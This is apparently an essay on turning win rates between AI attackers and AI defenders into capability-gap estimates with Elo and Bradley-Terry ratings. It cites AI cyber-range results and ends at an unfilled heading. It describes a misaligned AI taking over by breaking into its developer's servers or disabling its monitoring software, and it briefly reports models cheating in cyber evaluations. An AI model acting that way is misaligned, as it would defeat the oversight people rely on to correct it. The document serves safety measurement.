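# Converting AI attacker versus AI defender win rates into capability gap estimates

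## What a win rate against AI defenders measures, and why a capability gap is wanted from it

When one AI system repeatedly attacks a target that another defends, the win rate is the share of contests that one of them wins. Win rates are fairly easy to convert into ratings. Chess has done this for decades with the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and researchers now fit similar ratings to AI attackers and defenders. It is much harder to convert ratings into a capability gap, which is the difference in general capability between attacker and defender. General capability means broad competence measured outside the contest, for example with an index built from many benchmarks. A system may be a strong or weak attacker for its general capability, and its rating alone is not enough to determine which.

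Researchers want to estimate capability gaps largely because they are concerned about an AI takeover. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It would have taken over if it, perhaps running as many copies, gained so much control over computers, money or institutions that people could no longer correct it or shut it down. Accounts of how this might happen differ, but nearly all seem to require the AI to get past someone's defences. For instance, it might have to break into the servers of the company that runs it or disable the software that monitors its behaviour.

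How capable an AI must be to carry out an attack depends on what the defenders have. Suppose an AI system could break into any corporate network as those networks stood at the start of 2026. If defenders get an equally strong system a few months earlier and use it to repair the flaws it finds and watch for intruders, the attacker may get nowhere. If they get no such help, a weaker attacker might succeed. The useful quantity is therefore the required margin, which is the capability gap in the attacker's favor at which an attack of a stated kind succeeds with a stated probability. The probability matters as much as the kind of attack. A criminal who tries a thousand companies can accept one success in a hundred, but a misaligned AI that people will shut down after its first failed attempt needs a much higher chance of success.

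Defenders already use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on software makers that now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using them to test a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

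Attackers and defenders with equal access to AI may not be evenly matched, though. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Any conversion from win rates to capability gaps has to allow for this with a role handicap, the rating difference by which an attacker falls short of even odds against a defender of equal general capability. If Chismon is right, the role handicap in real networks is currently negative, which means that attackers have the advantage.

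### Fixed targets and active defenders

Most published measurements of AI hacking ability involve no defender. The evaluator sets up software or a network with weaknesses, has the model attack it, and records whether the model reaches the goal. The target stays as the evaluator left it, whereas an active defender can patch (repair) the flaw the attacker is using, notice the intrusion, or cut off the affected machines during the attack.

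An exercise with human attackers shows how much defenders can vary. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its red team, a group that attacks organisations to test them, against two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time and with the same playbook. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first payload and took the affected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The red team still took over the whole Windows domain at both. If a win means control of the domain, the attackers won twice and the two defenders look the same, but if it means control without detection, the attackers won only once. The attackers' skill was the same in both places, so a score for the attackers alone could not have recorded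 the difference.

AISI's cyber ranges are the clearest case of tests against fixed targets. A range is a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a whole multi-step attack rather than solve a single puzzle. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

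In April, AISI reported that neither range had active defenders, defensive tools, or any penalty for a model whose actions would set off security alerts. It concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, which seems right. That summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed the same missing features.

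The latest results, from December 2026, come from a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still got through it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

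This is a large advance in attack. Zero Energy was better protected than The Last Ones, but it still had no defender who could notice an attack and respond to it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out the caveats in AISI's technical report. The range ran automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks activity it recognises as hostile. It had no security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts in a real company, and nobody, human or AI, responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a network misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards too.

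### Why a score on a range cannot give the gap

A capability gap is the difference between two capability levels, and a range provides at most one of them. A model's success rate on Zero Energy can be thought of as a comparison of the model's strength with the range's difficulty. But that difficulty is not a level of general capability, and Zero Energy can't be placed on a benchmark index because benchmarks can't be run on a range.

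In a sense, an attacker on a hardened network still faces a defender, but one whose work ended before the attack. SpecterOps and AISI made hundreds of choices in hardening Zero Energy that the attacker then had to overcome. If an AI system of known general capability had done the hardening, the result would be some evidence about the gap between that system and the attacker, though it would cover only prevention and not detection or response. But people did the hardening, and there is no agreed way to place a team of security engineers on the scale used for models.

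Difficulty labels do not get around the problem. The AI security company Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the models that AISI ran on Zero Energy:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
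| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the levels do not rank the targets correctly for these attackers. The two models' success rates differ by 49 percentage points on Easy challenges, by 15 on Medium ones and not at all on Elite ones, while on Zero Energy one model failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed run. The capability gap between the models was the same in every test, so the difference in success rates varied because the targets did. Success rates on Zero Energy also cannot separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, since both have perfect records, although the difference in their running times suggests that the newer model is a good deal stronger.

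A fixed target also puts no time pressure on the attacker. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview kept making progress on the ranges up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and expected more progress beyond it. A success rate on a range therefore depends partly on the token budget. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses and tried experiments, for 15 hours in a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, and no defender responded when an experiment failed. In CISA's exercise, the first response at the better-defended organisation came within minutes. It did not save that organisation, so a response would not necessarily have stopped the Astra models, but the Zero Energy runs don't show how many of them would have survived one.

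AI models can score very differently against defended and undefended targets. CyberArena is a tournament in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. Three models could all solve the same 30 tasks against undefended targets, but by the third round against opponents that patched, their capture rates were 52%, 37% and 35%, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026).

RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar judgement after repeating an earlier test with AI agents. In the earlier test, people attempted a set of hacking challenges with help from 2025 chatbots and mostly struggled, even with eight hours to work on the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on models available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than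 $20 in total. The researchers concluded that tests of this kind may be close to saturation, the point at which strong models all score near the top, and that relevant assessments "likely need to include active defenders". They added that offence-only tests leave out whatever help AI gives to the defence.

Sperisen and colleagues say that such assessments are difficult partly because the results depend on the defenders' skill. That is a nuisance for someone who wants to know only how good an attacker is. But this dependence makes the results useful for estimating a capability gap, provided that the defender is an AI system whose general capability can be measured. If the results did not depend on the defender, they could not be used to measure an attacker's lead over defenders.

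### From contest outcomes to a required margin

Getting from a pile of contest results to a required margin takes four steps, and each rests on an assumption of its own.

1. Outcomes to win rate. Count how often the attacker beats a given defender. This assumes a fixed rule for what counts as a win, and contests that are independent trials under the same conditions.
2. Win rate to rating difference. Take the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) where p is the probability of a win, and express it in Elo points, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. To use the result beyond the one pairing assumes additivity: the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must give the difference between A and C.
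3. Rating difference to capability gap. Find out how many rating points go with a given difference in general capability, after allowing for the role handicap. This assumes that general capability drives results in these contests, and does so at a steady rate over the range of systems in question.
4. Capability gap to required margin. Choose an attack and a probability of success, and find the gap that gives that probability. This assumes that a relation fitted to contests which people can safely run also holds for attacks that nobody has run, probably at larger gaps.

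The assumptions get stronger down the list, but even the first is not trivial. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 contests in which teams of AI agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own, and compares attack with defence using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in both roles. The most common outcome was a draw in which neither side captured anything and both kept their services running. Attackers won 3 of the 23 contests. If a first foothold on an opponent's machine had counted as a win, they would have won 9, raising their win rate from 13% to 39% with no change in either side's ability. The comparison between attack and defence also changed when a successful defence had to keep the service available, and again when it had to shut the attacker out completely. Anyone converting these results into ratings must also decide how to treat the draws, which made up more than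 half of the contests.

A model can also reach the goal in a way the evaluator did not mean to allow. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who counts successes without reading the transcripts will record such runs as wins, and they will then count as evidence of the model's strength in every later step of the analysis.

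## From win counts to a rating difference

A contest between an attacker and a defender can end in more than two ways, so evaluators must sort the outcomes into wins and losses before they can calculate a win rate. The attack may succeed, the defender may stop it, or it may fail without the defender doing anything, because the attack was poor or the target withstood it. Counting only successful attacks treats both kinds of failure as wins for the defender.

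### What counts as a win

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) shows how much this can distort a score. In the ACEA arena, one program attacks a chatbot that holds invented secrets, while another screens the messages going in and the replies coming out. The arena records which of four things ended each round: the defence blocked the message, the defence altered the reply, the chatbot refused on its own, or the attack succeeded.

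In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the chatbot itself refused all 30 attacks. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the defence blocked or filtered, and here it was zero. Converting the merged 30–0 record into a rating by the methods below would give this defence a lead of at least 390 points over the attacker, all of it due to the chatbot's refusals. With the weakest defence in the study, the attacker succeeded in none of 30 rounds against one target model and in 21 of 30 against another. The second result is a lead of about 147 points for the attacker.

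The merged count suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the whole system, including the target chatbot, would have withstood the attacks. But a capability gap compares the attacker with the defender, and an attack that the chatbot refuses on its own provides no evidence about the defender. ACEA partly solves this by running blocked messages on the chatbot anyway and scoring the replies without delivering them, which shows whether each attack would have worked without the defence. An evaluator could then rate the defence only on the attacks that would have. Few such attacks exist when the chatbot is robust, and Shen and colleagues conclude that measuring a defence's contribution requires a permissive target.

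Draws raise a similar problem. Suppose that in 100 contests the attacker wins 10, the defender wins 30 and 60 end with neither side achieving anything. If the evaluator discards the draws, the attacker's win rate is 25% and its rating deficit is 191 points. Counting each draw as half a win makes the rate 40% and the deficit 70 points. If the defender only has to hold out, the draws are defensive wins, the rate is 10% and the deficit is 382 points.

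Draws are usually counted as half a win, but this can bias the estimated rating difference. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes a new rating system for correspondence chess that models the chance of a draw as depending on the players' strength. The old system didn't suit the game, so ratings stagnated and the best players became hard to tell apart. If two strong AI systems draw more often than two weak ones, counting draws as half-wins will pull the strong pairings towards even odds, whatever the real difference between them. For takeover-relevant attacks, it seems better to count a win only when the attacker reaches a stated goal within a stated time, count everything else as a loss, and separately record attacks that fail without the defender's intervention.

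### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and supposes that *i* beats *j* with probability

p = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The odds of a win, p/(1−p), are then simply sᵢ/sⱼ. A player with three times the strength of another wins three games for each one it loses. Taking natural logarithms, and writing θ for ln *s*, gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = θᵢ − θⱼ.

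So the log-odds of a win equal a difference between two numbers, one for each player. Since 400 Elo points mean odds of 10 to 1, one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and the rating difference D is

D = 400·log₁₀(p/(1−p)).

In the other direction, p = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 | 100 |
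| 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 | 200 |
| 91% | 10.1 to 1 | 2.31 | 402 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 1,200 |

The rating difference changes slowly with win rate near 50% and very quickly near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 122. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) adds about 400 points. An attacker that can fail at most once in a thousand attempts therefore needs a rating lead about 50% larger than one that can fail once in a hundred.

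Rating differences add because the model multiplies odds. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1. In points, the differences are 191 and 120, which add up to 311. Real players can break this pattern, for instance when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A published list therefore needs a fixed reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, fixes one reference model at 1,114 points. Ratings of 1,500 in two different tournaments are unrelated unless the tournaments share players.

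### Updating after each game, or fitting everything at once

The formula for D is enough when there are only two players. With more players, the evaluator finds the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable, called the maximum-likelihood fit. At this fit, each player's expected total wins over the games it played equals the number it actually won. The order of the games does not affect the fit.

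Chess does it another way. After each game, a player's rating R changes to

R + K(y − e),

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, e is the probability of winning that the current ratings imply, and K is a constant. With K = 20, a win over an equal opponent is worth 10 points and a win over an opponent 400 points weaker is worth just under 2. This suits human players, whose strength changes, because old games gradually lose their influence. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games.

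The choice of K can change which conclusion the ratings seem to support. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered an AI agent on the public ladder of an online strategy game for two months. They then recomputed the ratings of all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games played in those months, starting each player at 1,500. To test how secure the agent's lead was, they resampled whole days of play 20,000 times and counted how often another player's rating was at least as high as the agent's.

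| K | Agent's lead over the next player | Chance that another player is as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% |

All three rows use the same games, and the lead hardly changes between them, but its certainty changes greatly. At K = 40, a rating depends on about the last ten games, and among thousands of players someone is usually having a good run. Anyone who reported only the lead at K = 40 would be right about its size but have little reason to be confident in it.

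An AI model whose weights and tools stay fixed doesn't get better or worse between contests, so there is no reason to give its early results less weight. A single fit to all the results is the better choice. Straka and colleagues use a single fit when they compare saved versions of their agent. Updating the rating makes sense only if a side changes, as a defender does when it keeps its patches from one contest to the next. Even then, it is clearer to treat the defender before and after patching as two players.

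### How much a run of contests can establish

An attacker that wins 48 of 50 contests has a win rate of 96%, odds of 24 to 1, and a rating difference of 552 points. One more win would raise the difference to 676 points, and one fewer would lower it to 478. The estimate is this sensitive because nearly all of the information about how often the attacker loses comes from only two contests.

The Wilson method, a standard approximation for proportions, gives a 95% confidence range of about 86.5% to 98.9% for the true win rate, which converts to a lead of 323 to 781 points. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 320 to 924. The two methods nearly agree at the lower end but differ by more than 140 points at the upper end, where the data constrain the estimate least. One should compute the range for the win rate first and then convert its two ends,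 because reporting 552 plus or minus a fixed error would hide how lopsided the uncertainty is.

If the attacker wins all 50 games, the formula gives an infinite rating difference, but the data support only a lower bound. A player with win rate p wins 50 times in a row with probability p⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 94.2%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore a win rate of 94.2%, or a lead of 484 points.

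A short run of wins without a loss is weak evidence of a very high win rate. The Generals.io agent beat the strongest earlier rule-based bot 13–0, from which Straka and colleagues derive a lower bound of 79% on its win rate, equivalent to a lead of about 230 rating points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the Zero Energy range support a success rate of at least 78%. Showing at the same confidence level that an attacker wins at least 99% of the time takes 299 wins in a row, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. Nobody is likely to run a multi-hour attack on a defended network three thousand times, so direct evidence of very high reliability will be rare, and estimates of it will have to come from extrapolation.

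Published ratings often hide this, because rating software returns a finite number even for a perfect record. It does so by using a prior, an assumption about how ratings are spread before any results come in. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) rates AI models by having robots that the models designed fight each other in simulation. Its fit assumes that each rating comes from a normal distribution centred on 1,000 with a standard deviation of 800.

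If just two players have a record of 50–0, the results push their ratings apart and that prior pulls them together, and the two balance at a difference of about 1,020 points. With a standard deviation of 400 the difference would be about 820, and with 1,600 about 1,230. These estimates differ only because of the prior, since the contest results are the same in each case. The contests themselves still support only a difference of at least 484 points. This dependence on the prior is a milder problem in ArtifactArena, where every robot faces many opponents and even the top one loses some matches. It could be severe in a small table of AI attackers against AI defenders with several cells at 100%.

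Chess has a simpler version. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises the International Chess Federation (FIDE), explains his proposal to add two imaginary draws against an 1,800-rated opponent to every newcomer's results. If one side beats another 50–0, adding two imaginary draws between them would give the winner 51 points out of 52, which corresponds to a rating lead of 683.

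These calculations also assume that contests are independent, and they may not be. Shen and colleagues ran one pairing three times, for 30 rounds each, and the attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. Their attacker receives hints from earlier rounds, so a run that starts badly may continue differently from one that starts well, and the 90 rounds give less information than 90 independent trials would. The remedy is to resample whole runs, much as Straka and colleagues resampled whole days. Tiwary and colleagues resampled both the match results and the runs in which the models designed their robots.

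Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) observed in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* that evaluations of AI agents with Elo typically treated measured outcomes as free of noise. They worked out how many games a confident ranking needs and how to carry the uncertainty in each win rate through to the final ranking. The number of games needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference to be detected, so halving that difference requires about four times as many games.

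### Which curve to use at the extremes

The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is one choice among many. The general form in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) allows any curve that rises from 0 to 1 to link a rating difference to a probability of winning. The scale is also a convention. FIDE uses 400, while FIFA, football's governing body, uses 600.

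Arpad Elo, who designed the chess rating system, began by assuming that a player's performance in each game is normally distributed around their rating, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the player who performs better wins (*The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, 1978). The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200·√2, or about 283 points. A win rate of p therefore implies a rating difference of 283z, where z is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it.

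The logistic and normal curves give almost identical rating differences for ordinary win rates. A 76% win rate means a difference of 200 points on either curve. The estimates diverge at higher rates. The logistic curve gives 402 points at 91%, 798 at 99% and 1,200 at 99.9%, while the normal curve gives 379, 658 and 874. The normal curve has thinner tails, so upsets become rare at smaller rating differences.

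For a single pairing, the choice between the logistic and normal curves makes no practical difference, provided that one converts back with the same curve. It matters when differences are added together. Suppose that A beats B 91% of the time, B beats C 91% of the time, and C beats D 91% of the time. A should then lose to D about once in 1,000 contests on the logistic curve, but about once in 35,000 on the normal curve. Contests between neighbours can't show which curve is right, because both fit those results perfectly.

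Chess has the most data on lopsided games. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) analyses 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010. The table compares some of its results with the two curves' predictions.

| Rating difference | Games | Favourite's actual score | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,642 | about 70% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 240 | 3,180 | about 76% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
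| 400 | 836 | 88.2% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 682 | 60 | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 700 | 53 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

Favourites scored less than both curves predicted across the whole range. Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, and that the shape of the curve fitted well once he shrank every difference to five-sixths. He calls this curve logistic, but it is FIDE's own table, which comes from the normal distribution. The distinction matters at large rating gaps, since after the shrinking an 800-point favourite should score 97.9% on the logistic curve and 99.1% on the normal one. Sonas found scores of 98% to 100% at gaps of 700 to 900 points, which fits the normal curve somewhat better.

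Other evidence supports the logistic curve. According to *Simulating Ability* (2013), the United States Chess Federation switched from a normal curve to a logistic one after finding that the logistic curve matched real outcomes better. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes a later count by Sonas of games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 out of 199, or 96.5%. Even at the smallest possible gap in these games, about 600 points, the normal curve predicts 98.3% and the logistic curve 96.9%. The logistic curve's heavier tail fits this result better, though stretched ratings could produce the same shortfall.

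Which function fits best can also depend on which players are included. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) reports that Sonas argued in 2002 for a straight line instead of either curve. The line fits games between strong players, but when he later looked at all rated players, the curve fitted better.

FIDE has repeatedly changed how it treats extreme rating gaps. It long counted any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, which capped a favourite's expected score at 92%. FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) ended rating for rapid and blitz games with a gap of 600 points or more if one player was above 2600. In October 2025 FIDE abolished the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 and above. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* reports that, under the full table, a favourite more than 735 points ahead has an expected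 score of 100% and gains nothing from winning. The true figure is below 100%, and the table reaches 100% only through rounding.

So chess doesn't decide between the curves, but it does show that the error in the scale can be larger than the difference between them. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) fits a logistic curve to real games, and in that fit odds of 10 to 1 correspond to about 500 listed points rather than 400. By 2024 Sonas was reporting that players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%, which the formula would convert to 131 points. Some of this shrinkage occurs in any list of noisy ratings, because the players at the top are partly strong and partly lucky. The practical advice for AI contests is to trust the conversion for win rates between about 10% and 90%, to report results under both curves outside that range, and to check predictions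 against contests that weren't used in the fit.

### Who enters, and which results count

A fitted rating depends on the other players in the pool. Sonas traces much of the stretching in chess to newcomers. After 2015 it became easier to get a first rating, and large numbers of young players entered with ratings below their real strength. They took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. By 2024, the differences in actual performance between players rated 1000 to 2000 were only about 60% as large as their ratings implied. Sonas persuaded FIDE to raise the ratings of everyone below 2000 in a single adjustment.

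Fitting all results at once avoids this drift, but the ratings still depend on who takes part, because players who seldom meet are compared mainly through shared opponents. If A beats B in 30 of 40 contests, C beats B in 20 of 40, and C beats A in 3 of their 4 meetings, the fit puts A about 124 points ahead of C. If the evaluator then removes B, only the four direct meetings remain, and C leads A by 191 points. Developers often retire AI models, so this could happen in practice. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing an influential player from a leaderboard can reorder many of the others.

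A handful of results can affect a ranking as much as a player can. Huang and colleagues looked for the Chatbot Arena votes with the most influence on the ranking, removed them and refitted the rating model. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed the top model. In a set of 57,477 votes from the same site, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to drop only 5 or reverse only 3. MT-Bench, a smaller comparison of models with expert judges and carefully written prompts, was much less sensitive, and changing its top model took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes.

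These results are less worrying for a capability gap than for a leaderboard. The researchers chose the votes that would have the largest effect, and random changes barely moved the overall ranking. The leader can also change with only a small shift in ratings when the top two models are nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the challenger to be ahead by more than the confidence ranges, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

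Tournaments of AI attackers and defenders are far smaller than Chatbot Arena. Of the datasets that Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested, the closest in size has 278 tennis matches between ten players, and reversing 3 results changed the leader. An evaluator who credits the defence with three attacks that failed on their own, or the attacker with three runs in which it cheated, has reversed or invented that many results without noticing. Refitting the ratings without each player in turn, and again with the doubtful contests scored the other way, takes little work and would show whether the ranking depends on one player or a few doubtful results.

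Choosing among versions of a model can also inflate its rating. Suppose a developer tests five equally good versions of an attacker in 50 contests each, against a defender that each version beats half the time. By luck alone, the best of the five will win about 58% of its contests on average, and reporting only that result adds about 57 points to the attacker's rating. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version first and then rating it in new contests. Tiwary and colleagues picked each model's best robot in one tournament and rated it in a new one. They later replayed the contests between the 21 winning robots from new starting positions, and 201 of the 210 pairs finished in the same order.

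## Separate ratings for attack and defence

The ratings described so far give each player one strength, but an AI system that both attacks and defends needs two, because it may be much better in one role than in the other. Sport has the same problem with teams that are stronger at home than away. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) treats the team at home and the team on the road as separate players. An evaluator can likewise treat a system as one player when it attacks and another when it defends. The only difference from an ordinary tournament is that attackers face only defenders.

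### The model and its free constant

Write aᵢ for the attack rating of system i and dⱼ for the defence rating of system j. The model is

ln(pᵢⱼ/(1−pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i's attack beats j's defence. Multiplying by 174 puts everything in Elo points, as below. An attacker rated 1,300 who meets a defender rated 1,500 is 200 points short of even odds and should win 24% of the time.

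As with single ratings, adding the same number c to every attack and defence rating changes no prediction, because the log-odds are still (aᵢ + c) − (dⱼ + c) = aᵢ − dⱼ. In a full table, where every attacker faces every defender, no other change to the ratings leaves every prediction the same. Suppose that new ratings a′ and d′ give the same predictions as a and d. Then a′ᵢ − aᵢ = d′ⱼ − dⱼ for every attacker i and every defender j. The left side doesn't depend on j and the right side doesn't depend on i, so both equal the same constant for all i and j. With m attackers and n defenders, the model therefore has m + n − 1 free parameters.

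The constant cancels when one attacker is compared with another, so contests do measure how much stronger one attacker is. The same holds for two defenders. But the difference between an attack rating and a defence rating only restates the odds of that pairing. Suppose a developer reports that its model has an attack rating of 1,600 and a defence rating of 1,400. These ratings imply only that the model should win 76% of the time when it attacks a copy of itself. They don't show that the model is better at attack than at defence. The reason for the win rate could be that it attacks well, that it defends badly, or that the contest is easy for any attacker.

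Educational testing uses the same formula, called the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty (*Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, 2025). A hardened network with nobody defending it is like a test item and could be another column in the table. If the same attackers faced both the network and some AI defenders, with the same rule for a win, the fit would show how many points harder the network was than each defender.

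### Which pairings the table needs

Not every attacker has to meet every defender. The pairings can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each attacker and each defender and a line between each pair that has played. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) shows that the observed pairings determine all the ratings, apart from the constant, if the lines join all the points into one group. If the points fall into separate groups, ratings can be compared only within a group.

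Suppose one laboratory tests two attackers against two defenders, and another laboratory does the same with four different systems. Each laboratory's ratings then have their own free constant, and nothing links the two. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of data can then rank players from different groups. A single pairing across the laboratories would link the ratings, but its error would enter every cross-laboratory comparison. If that pairing had 50 contests and the attacker won 10, each such comparison would have a standard error of at least 61 points, however many contests the laboratories ran internally.

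If systems A and B only attack each other, the table is disconnected, because A's attack meets only B's defence and B's attack meets only A's defence. The results therefore can't show which system is the better attacker. Adding one self-pairing, in which a system attacks a copy of itself, connects the table. With three systems that all attack each other, the table is connected even without self-pairings.

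Rating software may not warn the user when two groups are disconnected. If it uses a prior, it will place both groups around the same average and print a single ranking, which amounts to assuming that both laboratories tested equally strong systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a leaderboard and found that sparse, disconnected comparisons produced rankings that differed from the true ones, while dense comparisons recovered them.

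Even a connected table may not yield finite ratings. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition, which Ford proved in 1957: for every way of splitting the players into two groups, each group must contain a player who has beaten someone in the other. A table fails this condition if any attacker never wins or any defender never loses. Strong defenders and few contests make both cases common, so tables of AI attacks will often fail unless evaluators pool results.

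### Fixing the constant by letting a system attack itself

To put attack and defence on one scale, the evaluator needs a pairing in which the two sides are equal in some known sense. The natural choice is to pair a system with itself, so that attacker and defender have the same general capability.

Suppose the reference system wins 20% of these contests as attacker. Its odds are 1 to 4, which gives the attacker a role handicap of 400·log₁₀4, or about 241 points. Subtracting 241 from every defence rating gives a scale on which the reference system has the same rating in both roles. On this scale, an attacker rated 241 points above the reference system would have an even chance against it.

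The calculation is sound for the system that played, but applying it to other systems requires a further assumption. Each defence rating combines the defender's own skill with a handicap h that belongs to the contest, so the log-odds of an attacker win are (attack skill) − (defence skill) − h. Setting h to 241 assumes that the reference system is equally skilled in both roles. If it is 100 points better at attack, the contest's handicap is 341 points, and the system's extra attack skill offsets 100 points of it. Win rates cannot distinguish these cases, because defence skill and h affect the results only through their sum.

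*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) provides some evidence on how much role skill varies between models. Ten language models played games in which a minority with secret roles faces a majority, and each model received a separate rating for each side. Each model also played against itself. In the game Werewolves, the secret side won 37% of games when GPT-5-mini filled every seat and 90% when Gemma3-12B did. These win rates convert to handicaps for the secret side of about 92 and −382 points. The rules were the same, so the handicap depends on the model as well as the game, and a value measured with one of these models would be badly wrong for the other.

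GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against the other models, but 37% against itself. Separate ratings for attack and defence can account for this difference. GPT-5-mini was also very good at playing the majority side, so its werewolves faced much tougher opposition when it played itself. A role handicap has to come from matched sides, not from a system's average tournament record.

He and colleagues also tried another baseline, in which every player moves at random. This isolates the effect of the rules from any skill at the roles. The sides came out even in the game Resistance, but the secret side had a 200-point advantage in Chameleon. The method won't work for hacking, because an attacker choosing commands at random would essentially never get into a defended network, so the handicap would be close to infinite.

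### A worked example with three models

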